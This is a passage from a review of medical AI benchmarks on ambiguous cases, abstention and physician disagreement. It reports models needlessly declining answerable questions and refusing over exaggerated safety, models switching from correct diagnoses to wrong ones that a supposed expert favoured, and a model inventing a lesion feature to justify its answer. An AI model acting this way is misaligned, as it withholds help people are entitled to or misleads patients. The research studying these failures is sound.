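The distances are also a poor measure of competence. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that got only 58.4% of the clear cases right, was as close to the physicians as any model by Wasserstein distance, possibly because its answers vary more from one attempt to the next, regardless of the case. As with *MENTALBENCH*, results on the ambiguous cases need to appear alongside results on the clear ones.

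A more basic problem with the comparison is that the panel's spread comes from differences between five people, while the model's comes from asking one system five times. A physician who thinks C is slightly better than D would probably answer C all five times, and nobody would call that overconfident. A fairer test would ask the model to predict how a panel of emergency physicians would vote, or to name every level a reasonable physician might choose.

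Pooling the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to a panel of physicians, reducing the distances to 0.191 and 0.738. But more than half of the pooled answers fell on a single level in 91.2% of the ambiguous cases, whereas the physicians' votes were about as concentrated in only 8.3%. The pooled answers were also more urgent than the physicians' by about a third of a level on average. Disagreement among models would be an inexpensive way to find ambiguous cases, but it would have missed most of these cases.

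### Replacing one physician with a model

The researchers also replaced one physician at a time on each panel with a model's most frequent answer and checked whether the panel's middle vote changed. It did in 31.7% to 38.6% of substitutions, depending on the model.

Replacing one doctor can easily change a divided panel's middle vote, so those figures are less striking than they sound. In the invented panel A, B, C, C, D, the middle vote is C. If one member were replaced by a doctor from a group with the same mix of opinions as the panel, the middle vote would change 24% of the time. Comparing a model with a sixth physician would be more useful, and would require one more human rating per case.

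All 12 models slightly raised the panel's agreement. GPT-5-mini had the largest effect, raising alpha by 0.096, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, raising it by 0.001. The researchers treat a larger increase as better. That is debatable for ambiguous cases, because a model can raise agreement by choosing a middle level, which is never far from anyone's vote.

### Describing the uncertainty and resolving it

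In another experiment, GPT-5.4 received each ambiguous case along with the physicians' votes. It had to explain what caused the disagreement, identify what information would resolve it, and choose one level. An emergency physician from outside the panel then reviewed 20 cases where the votes were very widely split and GPT-5.4 had changed its earlier answer. The physician first chose a level and described the source of the uncertainty, then rated GPT-5.4's description from 1 to 5 without knowing that a model had written it.

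The descriptions averaged 4.75, and none scored below 4. But the reviewer chose the same level as GPT-5.4 in only 10 of the 20 cases, and matched the panel's middle vote in only 6. One patient had pupils of unequal size after a blow to the head. For both the reviewer and GPT-5.4, the deciding question was whether the difference was new, but the reviewer would have sent the patient to the emergency department and GPT-5.4 would have kept the patient at home. In a case about a bat, the question for both was whether it could have touched the person's skin, but GPT-5.4 chose the emergency department and the reviewer chose home.

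This is encouraging for a model that can ask questions, because it seems able to identify which fact to ask about. The concern is that a model that must choose a diagnosis without asking may resolve the same doubt in a way that a physician would not. The evidence is thin, however, since it comes from one reviewer and 20 unusual cases, with no descriptions by other physicians for comparison.

A model that sees a split vote might also invent a reason for it. To check this, the researchers took 40 cases on which the physicians had agreed completely, half emergencies and half suitable for home care, and attached false votes showing disagreement. GPT-5.4 still chose the right level for 18 of the 20 home-care cases but only 14 of the 20 emergencies. Some of those errors might have happened without the false votes, but the researchers thought the votes had swayed GPT-5.4 where the case description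 lacked detail.

### Script concordance tests

Medical schools use script concordance tests to turn expert disagreement into a score. The examinee reads a vignette with a proposed diagnosis, learns one new finding and says how much more or less likely it makes that diagnosis. A panel of experts has already answered the same question. The experts' most common answer usually earns full credit, and their other answers earn partial credit in proportion to the number of experts who chose them.

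An item based on the depression case might propose bipolar I disorder and then add that the patient's brother has bipolar disorder. Suppose ten psychiatrists answer as follows.

| Effect on the diagnosis | Psychiatrists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2: much less likely | 0 | 0 |
| −1: less likely | 0 | 0 |
| 0: no change | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| +1: more likely | 6 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| +2: much more likely | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

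The ten psychiatrists would average 0.77 on this item, so it makes more sense to compare a model's score with that of human experts than with a perfect score.

In a 2025 study in NEJM AI, McCoy and colleagues tested language models on such items. According to PCMedProject's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the benchmark has 750 questions from ten international datasets in several specialties. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the best of ten models scored 67.8%. Overall, the models did about as well as first- or second-year medical students and worse than senior residents and experts.

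The models treated irrelevant details as important roughly 90% of the time. If the new finding were that the patient had their appendix out as a child, for example, the psychiatrists would all answer 0, and a model that answered +1 would get no credit. In an ambiguous case, this error could lead a model to treat an incidental detail as decisive and settle on a diagnosis too early. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the low scores to overconfidence, and McCoy argues in ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* that some tuning meant to make models more helpful has made them more overconfident. The results are for models from 2025, and newer ones may weigh findings better.

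A script concordance test measures only part of the skill needed for an ambiguous case. It measures how much weight an examinee gives to one finding, but the examinee never has to say whether the diagnosis is settled. The scoring also rewards the experts' most popular answer, so a model that always predicted that answer would score 100% without showing that it knew the experts were divided. The distances in *AcuityBench* would penalize such a model.

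Some test writers remove the disagreement. For *ER-Reason* (2025), an emergency physician wrote script concordance items from real hospital notes, two others rated them independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. Each item therefore has a single consensus score, which is easier to use but hides whether the raters originally agreed. Benchmark designers who adjudicate should also publish the original votes.

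### Unnecessary tests and disputed advice

News reports in October 2026 said that chatbots struggle with unnecessary medical tests when doctors disagree. The reports were based on a paper by Ariel, Laban and colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. It draws on Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that doctors should usually avoid. Blizovsky (2026) explains in *Language models only rarely recommend unnecessary tests* that the researchers turned 15 of these recommendations into 225 scenarios. In some, the patient needed no test or treatment. Parallel versions added details that justified one, much like the resolved twins of an ambiguous case.

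*AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that the six models correctly advised against unnecessary care in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in 0.6%. The errors clustered in a few disputed areas. The models recommended an unneeded electrocardiogram for low-risk patients in 28.3% of responses, and an unneeded ultrasound for small thyroid nodules found by chance in 42.8%. If each of the 15 recommendations had the same number of scenarios, those two topics would account for almost 90% of the unnecessary tests.

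Ariel's explanation is that the models learned doctors' hesitations along with their knowledge from medical literature. The pattern fits that explanation, but the scoring is also open to question because it uses the campaign's recommendation as the reference answer. If many competent doctors would order the ultrasound, a model that recommends it has taken one side of a disagreement among doctors, and counting its answer as an error assumes that the campaign is right. A panel of doctors voting on the same scenarios would show how many of these errors doctors share.

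The share of responses recommending an unnecessary test also varied between models on identical cases, from under 10% for some to 80% for others. A patient who asks only one chatbot would see a confident answer and no sign that other chatbots might answer differently.

### What else can split a panel

The main objection to this method is that doctors can disagree for reasons unrelated to the evidence in the case. A doctor may have misread a line or clicked the wrong box. In *AcuityBench*, one such slip can make a case count as ambiguous, as the panel A, C, C, C, C shows. If only 2% of votes were slips of two or more levels, about 64 of the 667 rated cases would contain at least one. The 2% rate is only illustrative, but 64 is large compared with the total of 217 ambiguous cases. A quick way to check for this, without new ratings, is to remove each vote in turn and see whether the case is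 still ambiguous. The panel A, B, C, C, D passes because its average distance stays above 0.75 whichever vote is removed, whereas the panel A, C, C, C, C fails because its average drops to 0 without the A.

Doctors on a panel can also disagree because local practice differs. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* uses thirty vignettes for which US guidelines on brain and spine imaging conflict with another country's. Each vignette contains enough information to judge whether a scan is appropriate, but an American and a French radiologist could still disagree. Naming the guideline in the question would resolve the disagreement. Local practice probably explains little of the disagreement in *AcuityBench*, because its physicians came from one university's emergency medicine department. The drawback of such a uniform panel, as Linzmayer and colleagues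 acknowledge, is that family doctors might judge cases differently, especially mild complaints.

Vague wording is harder to rule out as a cause of disagreement when patients wrote the text, and 133 of the 217 ambiguous cases are Reddit posts. One physician may take "my chest feels weird" to mean pain and another a flutter. Vagueness in the test's question or answer options is a flaw, but vagueness in a patient's description is a fair test of a model that can ask questions, because a doctor in a real consultation would ask what the patient meant.

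Re-rating and adjudication can help separate these causes. In re-rating, the same doctors judge the case again some weeks later, without seeing their earlier votes. In adjudication, they explain their votes to each other or to another expert.

| Cause of the split | Likely result of re-rating | Likely result of adjudication | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless rating | The odd vote changes | The doctor withdraws it | Correct the vote |
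| Local practice | Votes stay the same | Doctors cite different guidelines | Name the guideline |
| Vague question or options | Votes may drift | Doctors describe different tasks | Rewrite and rate again |
| Missing deciding fact | Votes may drift | Doctors name the same missing fact | Keep the case |
| Different judgement of the same facts | Votes stay the same | Doctors agree on the facts and still differ | Keep the case, with the votes as the reference answer |

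Re-rating mainly catches carelessness. Local practice and real differences of judgement both produce stable votes, so adjudication has to separate them. But adjudicators who know that a panel split will look for a reason. The reviewer of the 20 *AcuityBench* cases had seen the votes before describing the uncertainty. Mixing in some unanimous cases with false votes, as the researchers did for GPT-5.4, would show whether human reviewers also find doubt where there was none.

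The most direct way to check whether missing information caused a disagreement is to add that information to the case. Suppose ten psychiatrists split six to four between major depression and bipolar I disorder, and most of them say they would ask about past mania. The researchers can add a documented manic episode and show the new version to ten other psychiatrists. If nearly all of them choose bipolar I disorder, the missing history caused the split. If they still divide six to four, something else caused the split, and asking about past mania would not have helped a model choose a diagnosis.

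## Questions with no correct option and an option to abstain

Researchers can test whether a model will withhold an answer by deleting the correct option from an existing exam question and adding an option to abstain, such as "None of the Above". A short program can do this to thousands of questions, which is faster and much cheaper than collecting votes from a panel of doctors.

These questions differ from an ambiguous case because every diagnosis left on the list is wrong. Suppose the depression patient's record shows a past manic episode, so the diagnosis is bipolar I disorder, and the test writer deletes that option. The manic episode rules out major depressive disorder, and the other two options, persistent depressive disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, don't fit either. A model that is certain of bipolar I disorder should choose "None of the Above." In the ambiguous case, where past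 mania is unknown, that choice would be a mistake because one of the listed diagnoses may well be right.

### Accuracy and abstention in CLEAR

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to three sets of questions. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams and mostly tests factual knowledge. MedQA supplies the US-style exam cases. The third set is Clinical Challenges from the JAMA journals, where each complicated real case is followed by the question "What would you do next?" and four possible answers.

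The researchers tested 15 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The open models answered 1,200 questions from each set, and the two GPT models answered 400.

In one version of each question, the correct option appeared with one to three wrong ones (up to four for MedQA). A model's accuracy is the share of these questions it answers correctly. In the other version, an option to abstain replaced the correct option, and the model's abstention rate is the share of these questions on which it chooses that option. The table shows the results for the JAMA cases, with "None of the Above" as the option to abstain.

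| Wrong options | Average accuracy | Average abstention | GPT-5.2 accuracy | GPT-5.2 abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.1% | 55.8% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 36.8% | 83.8% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 52.5% | 26.0% | 78.5% | 50.7% |

With three wrong options and an option to abstain, a model choosing at random would abstain 25% of the time, so the average model did about as well as chance. All four Gemma 3 models and three of the four Qwen 2.5 models did worse than chance.

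Abstention also fell faster than accuracy as the number of wrong options grew. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a growing reluctance to abstain when the choices are noisier, but much of the fall follows from having more options to reject. If GPT-5.2 rejected each wrong option 84% of the time, independently of the others, it would reject all three only 59% of the time. The actual figure was 50.7%, so only the gap between 59% and 50.7% needs another explanation.

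### How the wording of the way out changes the result

The researchers also tried "I don't know" and "I need assistance" in place of "None of the Above". Each wording was tested in a separate run, as the only alternative to a wrong answer. On the JAMA cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 abstained about 50% of the time with "None of the Above", 25% with "I don't know" and 20% with "I need assistance". The averages across all 17 models followed the same order on all three question sets. With only one wrong option, the models chose "I need assistance" 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

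Guo and colleagues suspect that models abstain less when the wording gives them less authority. They attribute this to training on human feedback, which can reward a model for going along with the user. They did not test that explanation, and the three phrases also differ in meaning. If a model can identify the right next step but it isn't listed, "None of the Above" is a true answer and "I don't know" is a false one. That could explain why the model doesn't choose "I don't know", but choosing a wrong answer instead is still a mistake.

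In another experiment, the models were told to choose "None of the Above" if they could confidently rule out every listed answer and "I don't know" if they were not certain enough. On the JAMA cases, they chose "I don't know" 5% of the time on average and a wrong answer 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases in every question set. Choosing "I don't know" would have earned no credit, because "None of the Above" was always the reference answer, but models that were wrong so often should have been unsure much more often.

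Adding "I don't know" to the answer options also changed how often some models chose a wrong answer. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its rate of wrong answers rose by 3 points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. With 400 questions, changes that small could easily be due to chance. For some small models, the rate changed by 10 to 30 points, and the direction depended on whether they reasoned step by step before answering.

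A benchmark's abstention rate therefore depends partly on how its designers worded the abstention option. A rate measured with "None of the Above" can't be compared directly with one measured with "I don't know", and designers who report results for only one wording don't show how much the wording affects the rate.

### The "humility deficit" and model size

Guo and colleagues define a model's humility deficit as its accuracy when the correct answer is among the options minus its abstention rate when it is not. A model with 70% accuracy and a 30% abstention rate has a deficit of 40 points. The table gives the deficit for some of the models on the JAMA cases with three wrong options.

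| Model | Accuracy | Abstention | Humility deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 42.5% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.5% | 7.3% | 23.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.7% | 19.5% | 39.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 50.7% | 25.2% | 25.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7% | 34.4% | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |

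The deficit grew with model size in the Llama and Gemma families. It also grew overall in Qwen 2.5, from 25.8 points for the smallest model to 40.3 for the largest, but it barely changed in Qwen 3.

In all four open families, the largest model abstained more often than the smallest. The deficit grew because accuracy rose faster than abstention, so a growing deficit doesn't mean that larger models are less cautious. Llama 3.2 1B has almost no deficit, but that isn't a sign of caution, because it does no better than chance on either version. According to the paper's discussion, GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but in the paper's results it had the highest rate on these cases.

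A better score would count only the questions on which a model gets both versions right, as with an ambiguous case and its resolved twins. GPT-5.2's two rates imply that it got both right on between 29% and 51% of the JAMA cases. A model guessing at random would get both right on about 6%, so it would gain nothing from being equally bad at both.

### Other tests that remove the answer

Suhana Bedi and colleagues published an earlier version of this test in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer. In one question, they replaced "Reassurance", according to PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*. All six models they tested reasoned step by step before answering.

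The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that every model lost accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 dropped by 8.8 percentage points and o3-mini by 16.2, while the other four models dropped by 26.5 to 38.2. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are both trained to reason at length, so the results suggest that longer reasoning helps when the familiar answer is missing. They also fit the evidence from *From Small to Large* that part of a high exam score comes from using the answer options.

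*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi et al., 2026) introduced MedQAbstain, a benchmark that removes the correct answer from standard medical questions and adds the option "I abstain". The prompt presented abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. This framing matters because a model needs information about the harm of a wrong answer to weigh abstaining against guessing. The models still rarely abstained.

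The models rarely abstained even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options. This is stronger evidence of overcommitment than the other results, because nobody can choose a treatment or diagnosis for a patient they know nothing about. One possible reason is that models guess from cues in the options, which earns marks on an ordinary exam. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found that some large models could use such cues to pick the correct answer more than half the time without seeing the question.

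Newer models have the same problem. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models on 500 MedQA questions, half of them with the correct option removed. The instructions allowed the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. A second prompt encouraged them more strongly to abstain when uncertain. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong answer on the questions with no correct option.

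| Model | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

The safety prompt helped every model, which suggests that some wrong answers came from how the models interpreted the task. Exam questions normally have a correct option, so a model may answer as if these do too unless the prompt suggests otherwise. Even with the safety prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 chose a wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

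### When a remaining option is still reasonable

Deleting the best answer doesn't always make the others wrong. Exam questions often ask for the best next step, and a sensible doctor may also take the second-best step. If the best step for the depressed patient is to ask about past mania, and the test writer deletes it, "refer to a psychiatrist" is still good advice. A model that chooses the referral gets no credit for abstaining, although it has done nothing unsafe.

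This problem probably affects the JAMA cases most, because all of them ask what to do next. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check how close each wrong option was to the right one. In a related test, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), human annotators thought a clinician would abstain on only 38 of 49 altered questions. A doctor should therefore check a sample of the altered questions before anyone counts every failure to abstain as overconfidence. Questions that ask for a diagnosis are safer to alter, provided the case contains a fact that rules out each remaining option.

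### Hiding the lesion in a skin image

Researchers can also leave the question unchanged and remove the evidence. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) masked the main lesion in 200 images of skin conditions and asked MedGemma-4B, a small medical model that accepts images and text, for a diagnosis. The model still gave one in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

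The model also over-diagnosed basal cell carcinoma in ordinary images. It gave that diagnosis to nearly all the patients with lupus of the skin and to an image of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. It justified the sarcoidosis answer by describing a "pearly or waxy" lesion that wasn't in the picture, so a fluent explanation doesn't prove that the model used the evidence.

Wang and colleagues then told the model to describe the visible features of the lesion before deciding. With this prompt, it abstained on 72% of the masked images, up from 12%. The prompt also improved its accuracy on ordinary images, so the model had not simply started abstaining on everything.

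The equivalent for a written case would be to make the model list the evidence for each diagnosis before it answers. For the depression case, it would have to write that the record contains nothing about past mania. The analogy has limits, because noticing that a masked lesion leaves almost no evidence for any diagnosis is easier than recognizing that a case has real evidence for two, as the depression case does.

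### Wrong advice after a correct diagnosis

A model that is allowed to abstain won't necessarily do so when someone challenges its answer. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented 1,035 cases to seven models over several turns and asked for a diagnosis without offering any options, though the prompt allowed the model to abstain. Without adding new findings, they then told the model that experienced clinicians favored a different diagnosis, which was wrong, and asked it to reconsider. The model could still abstain.

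The first two columns of figures show how many of all cases went from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one or to an abstention. The last column shows how many of the new wrong diagnoses matched the advice.

| Model | Correct to wrong | Correct to abstention | Wrong diagnoses that matched the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.2% | 4.2% | 87.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.7% | 0.6% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3% | 1.6% | 73.3% |
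| MedGemma-27B | 30.9% | 7.4% | 97.2% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 19.5% | 4.8% | 90.6% |
| Med42-70B | 33.1% | 6.3% | 95.6% |
| Med42-8B | 37.3% | 2.8% | 96.4% |

Every model changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones more often than to abstentions. The four models trained specifically for medicine, at the bottom of the table, changed their correct answers most often. Models changed far fewer correct answers when the same wrong diagnosis came from neighbors without medical training. GPT-5-mini, for instance, switched to a wrong diagnosis in only 1.4% of cases.

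Some deference to experienced clinicians is reasonable, because their opinion is evidence and the model had no way to detect that the opinion was wrong. But when an expert suggests a different diagnosis from the model's, the model has two candidates and no new finding to help choose between them. It would be safer for the model to report this than to simply adopt the expert's diagnosis. The exact percentages are uncertain because an automatic scorer decided which diagnoses were correct. Two resident physicians who reviewed a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches the scorer had accepted.

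In another experiment, Fang and colleagues told the models that five clinicians disagreed, with one to four of them supporting the correct diagnosis and the rest supporting the wrong one. Six of the seven models abstained most when two clinicians supported the correct diagnosis and three the wrong one, and least when four supported the correct one. This is more like an ambiguous case, because two named diagnoses each have some support, and the results suggest that these models respond to a close split. But the doubt comes entirely from the clinicians' votes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would respond the same way to doubt arising from a patient's symptoms.

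### Needless hesitation

A model can also withhold an answer that it should give. Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) treat this as a safety failure in *CLINIC*, a benchmark that tests 13 models on 18 tasks in 15 languages. One task checks for "exaggerated safety". They define a safe model as one that responds proportionately to sensitive questions, without exaggerated caution. A model that refused to give the usual dose of paracetamol because overdoses are dangerous would fail that standard.

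CLINIC's separate honesty test measures how often a model, under instructions not to answer if unsure, abstains instead of giving a wrong answer. In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged about 95%, while the three medical models scored 40% to 42%. A model that answered "unsure" to every question would score 100%, so a benchmark also needs a check for indiscriminate abstention.

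Overcaution about a sensitive topic is different from overcaution about a diagnosis. A model could discuss overdoses freely and still refuse to name bipolar I disorder in a patient with a well-documented manic episode. Testing for overcaution about a diagnosis requires cases with enough evidence to make one.

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 models on questions about the contents of radiology reports. Adding one example of an unanswerable question to the prompt led the models to decline 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to those questions had scored 0.70 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer, compared with 0.75 for the questions they continued to answer. That difference is small enough to be chance, so there was no clear sign that the models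 mainly declined the questions they had answered worst.

Training can have the same effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to abstain when unsure. On a question about what a vaccine vial monitor, a heat-sensitive label, indicates, the model chose "I Don't Know" on the grounds that the question lacked context. The paper presents this as a successful abstention, but the answer key lists a correct option. Because the question is poorly worded, the abstention could defensibly be counted as a success or an error, and an abstention rate alone would not show that.

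Handler and colleagues left the correct option in half of their questions to check whether models abstained needlessly. On those questions, the safety prompt lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average for four of the five models. Grok 3, which had improved most on the questions with no correct option, lost more accuracy than the others, so some of its apparent gain in caution was a general tendency to abstain.

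### From no correct option to two plausible ones

Success on an answer-removal test is weak evidence of how a model handles two plausible diagnoses. A model can do well by working out the right diagnosis, seeing that it isn't listed and choosing "None of the Above", without having to recognise that the evidence is insufficient. The same model could still commit to a diagnosis of major depressive disorder in the ambiguous depression case.

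Failure is more informative, especially when the question or the lesion is hidden. A model that gives a diagnosis with no evidence can hardly be relied on to withhold one when the evidence is merely incomplete. But a model's failure rate on one kind of test may not match its rate on another. Handler and colleagues also gave their five models 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, and 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows how often each model, given the ordinary prompt, answered when it should have abstained.

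| Model | MedQA, no correct option | HealthBench | Questions written to provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 34% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 21% | 74% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 24% | 90% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 45% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 25% | 59% |

Of the five models, Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the altered exam questions and best on the questions written to provoke unsafe answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exam questions but second worst on HealthBench. Rankings of only five models are rough, but these don't support substituting one test for another.

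In open-ended tests, it is hard to decide what counts as holding back. In one HealthBench conversation, a patient described recurrent hand tremors with little other detail. Grok 3 gave a detailed differential diagnosis and some interim advice, then recommended follow-up care. Handler and colleagues use this reply as an example of premature closure. The reply may have been too long and too specific for so little information, but listing possible causes is also a way of withholding a diagnosis. Scoring such a list like a single confident diagnosis would penalize a model for keeping two diagnoses open.

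The answer-removal design would be more useful for ambiguous cases if every question offered two ways to abstain, "None of these diagnoses fits" and "More than one of these could be right, and the case doesn't settle which". The test could then use several versions of the same case, so that each response is correct at least once. In the table, the other options are persistent depressive disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which don't fit any version.

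| Past manic episode | Main diagnoses listed | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| On record | Major depressive disorder, bipolar I disorder | Bipolar I disorder |
| On record | Major depressive disorder only | None of these fits |
| Unknown | Major depressive disorder, bipolar I disorder | More than one could be right |

A model that always commits to an answer fails the last two versions, and a model that always declines in the same way fails at least two of the three. A model that is good at noticing when the correct option is missing but poor at recognising insufficient evidence would get the first two right and the third wrong. *CLEAR* cannot identify that pattern, because "I don't know" was never the correct answer when both ways of declining were available.

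## Cases revealed in stages: diagnose, ask or defer

In a real consultation, one question about past mania could settle the depression case. Some tests imitate this by revealing a case piece by piece and letting the model respond at each stage. A case can then start ambiguous and become clear, and the test can check whether the model's response changes at the right moment.

### Three actions at four levels of evidence

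*Decide, Ask, or Defer*, a study from October 2026, uses 50 patients from DDXPlus, a public collection of synthetic cases covering 49 conditions. The researchers created 200 states by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence in each patient's record. They tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra on every state.

A model saw the patient's age and sex, the evidence revealed so far and a list of candidate diagnoses. It could decide on a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. The prompt did not indicate whether any evidence was hidden, or how much. Only a model that chose to ask saw the list of hidden questions, without their answers. It picked one, received the answer from the patient's record, and then had to decide or defer. If the list had been visible from the start, a model could have taken it as a sign that the evidence was incomplete.

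The table shows each model's first choice across the 200 states. The last column covers only the 50 states in which the model had the whole record.

| Model | Decide | Ask | Defer | Asked with nothing left to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 2% |

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. They disagreed more often when they had the whole record, in 37 of 50 cases. In the most common split, Qwen asked while the other two decided. The settings may explain some of the difference, because GPT ran with reasoning turned off and the other two ran on their providers' defaults.

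Qwen asked for more information in half of the 50 complete cases, although all the available evidence had been provided. Asking was reasonable in at least some of these cases, because the model had no way to determine that the record was complete, and a complete record can still be insufficient for a diagnosis. When the researchers made Qwen either decide or abstain on the same cases, it decided in 44 and was wrong in nine.

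### Whether Qwen asked useful questions

To test whether Qwen's questions helped, the researchers compared the answer to the question it picked with the answer to a question drawn at random from the same hidden list. They could do this in 105 states.

With the answer it had chosen, Qwen decided in 71 states and was right in 46. With the random answer, it decided in 60 and was right in 40. Qwen therefore made 11 more decisions when it chose the question, and 6 more correct ones. The increase in decisions is on the edge of what chance could produce, and the increase in correct decisions is well within that range.

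In 24 of the 105 states, the random question was the same one Qwen had picked. In the other 81, Qwen's question led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times, with outcomes ranked from best to worst as correct diagnosis, deferral and wrong diagnosis. The comparison shows no sign of a large benefit from letting Qwen choose the question, but it could have missed a modest one because it covers only one model and one random draw per state.

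In the depression case, the equivalent risk is that a model asks about appetite, is told it is poor, and becomes confident enough to diagnose major depression while it is still unknown whether the patient has had mania.

### What a single "abstain" button hides

The researchers also ran Qwen on the same 200 states with only two choices, deciding or abstaining. The table compares the final outcomes, after any question and answer.

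| Outcome for Qwen | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained | 63 | not offered |
| Deferred | not offered | 67 |
| Asked with nothing left to reveal | not offered | 25 |

With the extra choices, Qwen gave 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones, so the choices did not make it safer overall. In the complete cases, wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two, but half of those cases ended with a request that nobody could answer.

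The two-choice test still does not distinguish asking from deferring. In 19 states, Qwen and Gemini asked while GPT deferred. If all three had chosen "abstain" instead, the test would have recorded perfect agreement in those states.

How often a model withholds a diagnosis also depends on its other options. Qwen withheld a diagnosis in 63 states when its only alternative was to abstain. With the same evidence, it withheld one at first in 163 states when it could ask or defer. A benchmark that reported only the 63 would make Qwen look far more willing to diagnose than it is when it can ask a question.

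The study can't show which model chose best. DDXPlus gives the right diagnosis for each patient but not the right action at each stage, so nobody knows in which of the 200 states a careful doctor would have asked.

### Marking the point where the evidence becomes sufficient

One way to judge the timing of an answer is to mark when the evidence first supports it. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,050 published case reports in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* They split each report into single findings, about 26 on average, and gave each case ten candidate diagnoses. The model receives one finding at a time and either waits for the next or gives a final answer. It can't choose which finding comes next, so the test covers when to stop but not what to ask.

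The sufficiency point is the first finding at which the evidence so far fits the correct diagnosis and rules out the other nine diagnoses. In one case, a 56-year-old man has been losing hearing in one ear for a year. The first eight findings, including a dull, thick eardrum and a clay-like substance in the middle ear, leave several diagnoses possible. The ninth, a tissue sample full of branching fungal threads, identifies a fungus ball.

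Three language models from different companies independently marked the sufficiency point, and the researchers kept a case only if all three chose the same finding. A fourth model checked the result. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 cases, and a majority judged 94% of them accurate. Requiring unanimity probably favours cases with one dramatic finding, such as a biopsy result. The sufficiency point comes late, on average at finding 21 of 26.

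The table shows when five of the nine models answered. "Thinking" means that the model reasoned at length before each response.

| Model | Too early | At the sufficiency point | Later | Never | Too early, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 49.7% | 38.3% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 36.6% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 94.1% |
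| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.6% | 27.0% | 11.0% | 37.4% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8% | 43.7% | 6.8% | 33.7% | not tested |

The models that least often answered too early tended to make the opposite mistake, reaching the end of a third or more of the cases without answering. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 gave no answer in 59.8% of cases.

Thinking made the timing much worse. With thinking, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered early in nearly all cases, up from a quarter, and the share of its answers that were right fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. The seven models tested with thinking were still early in 85.5% to 98.4% of cases even when an answer up to two findings early counted as on time, so imprecise marking doesn't explain the result.

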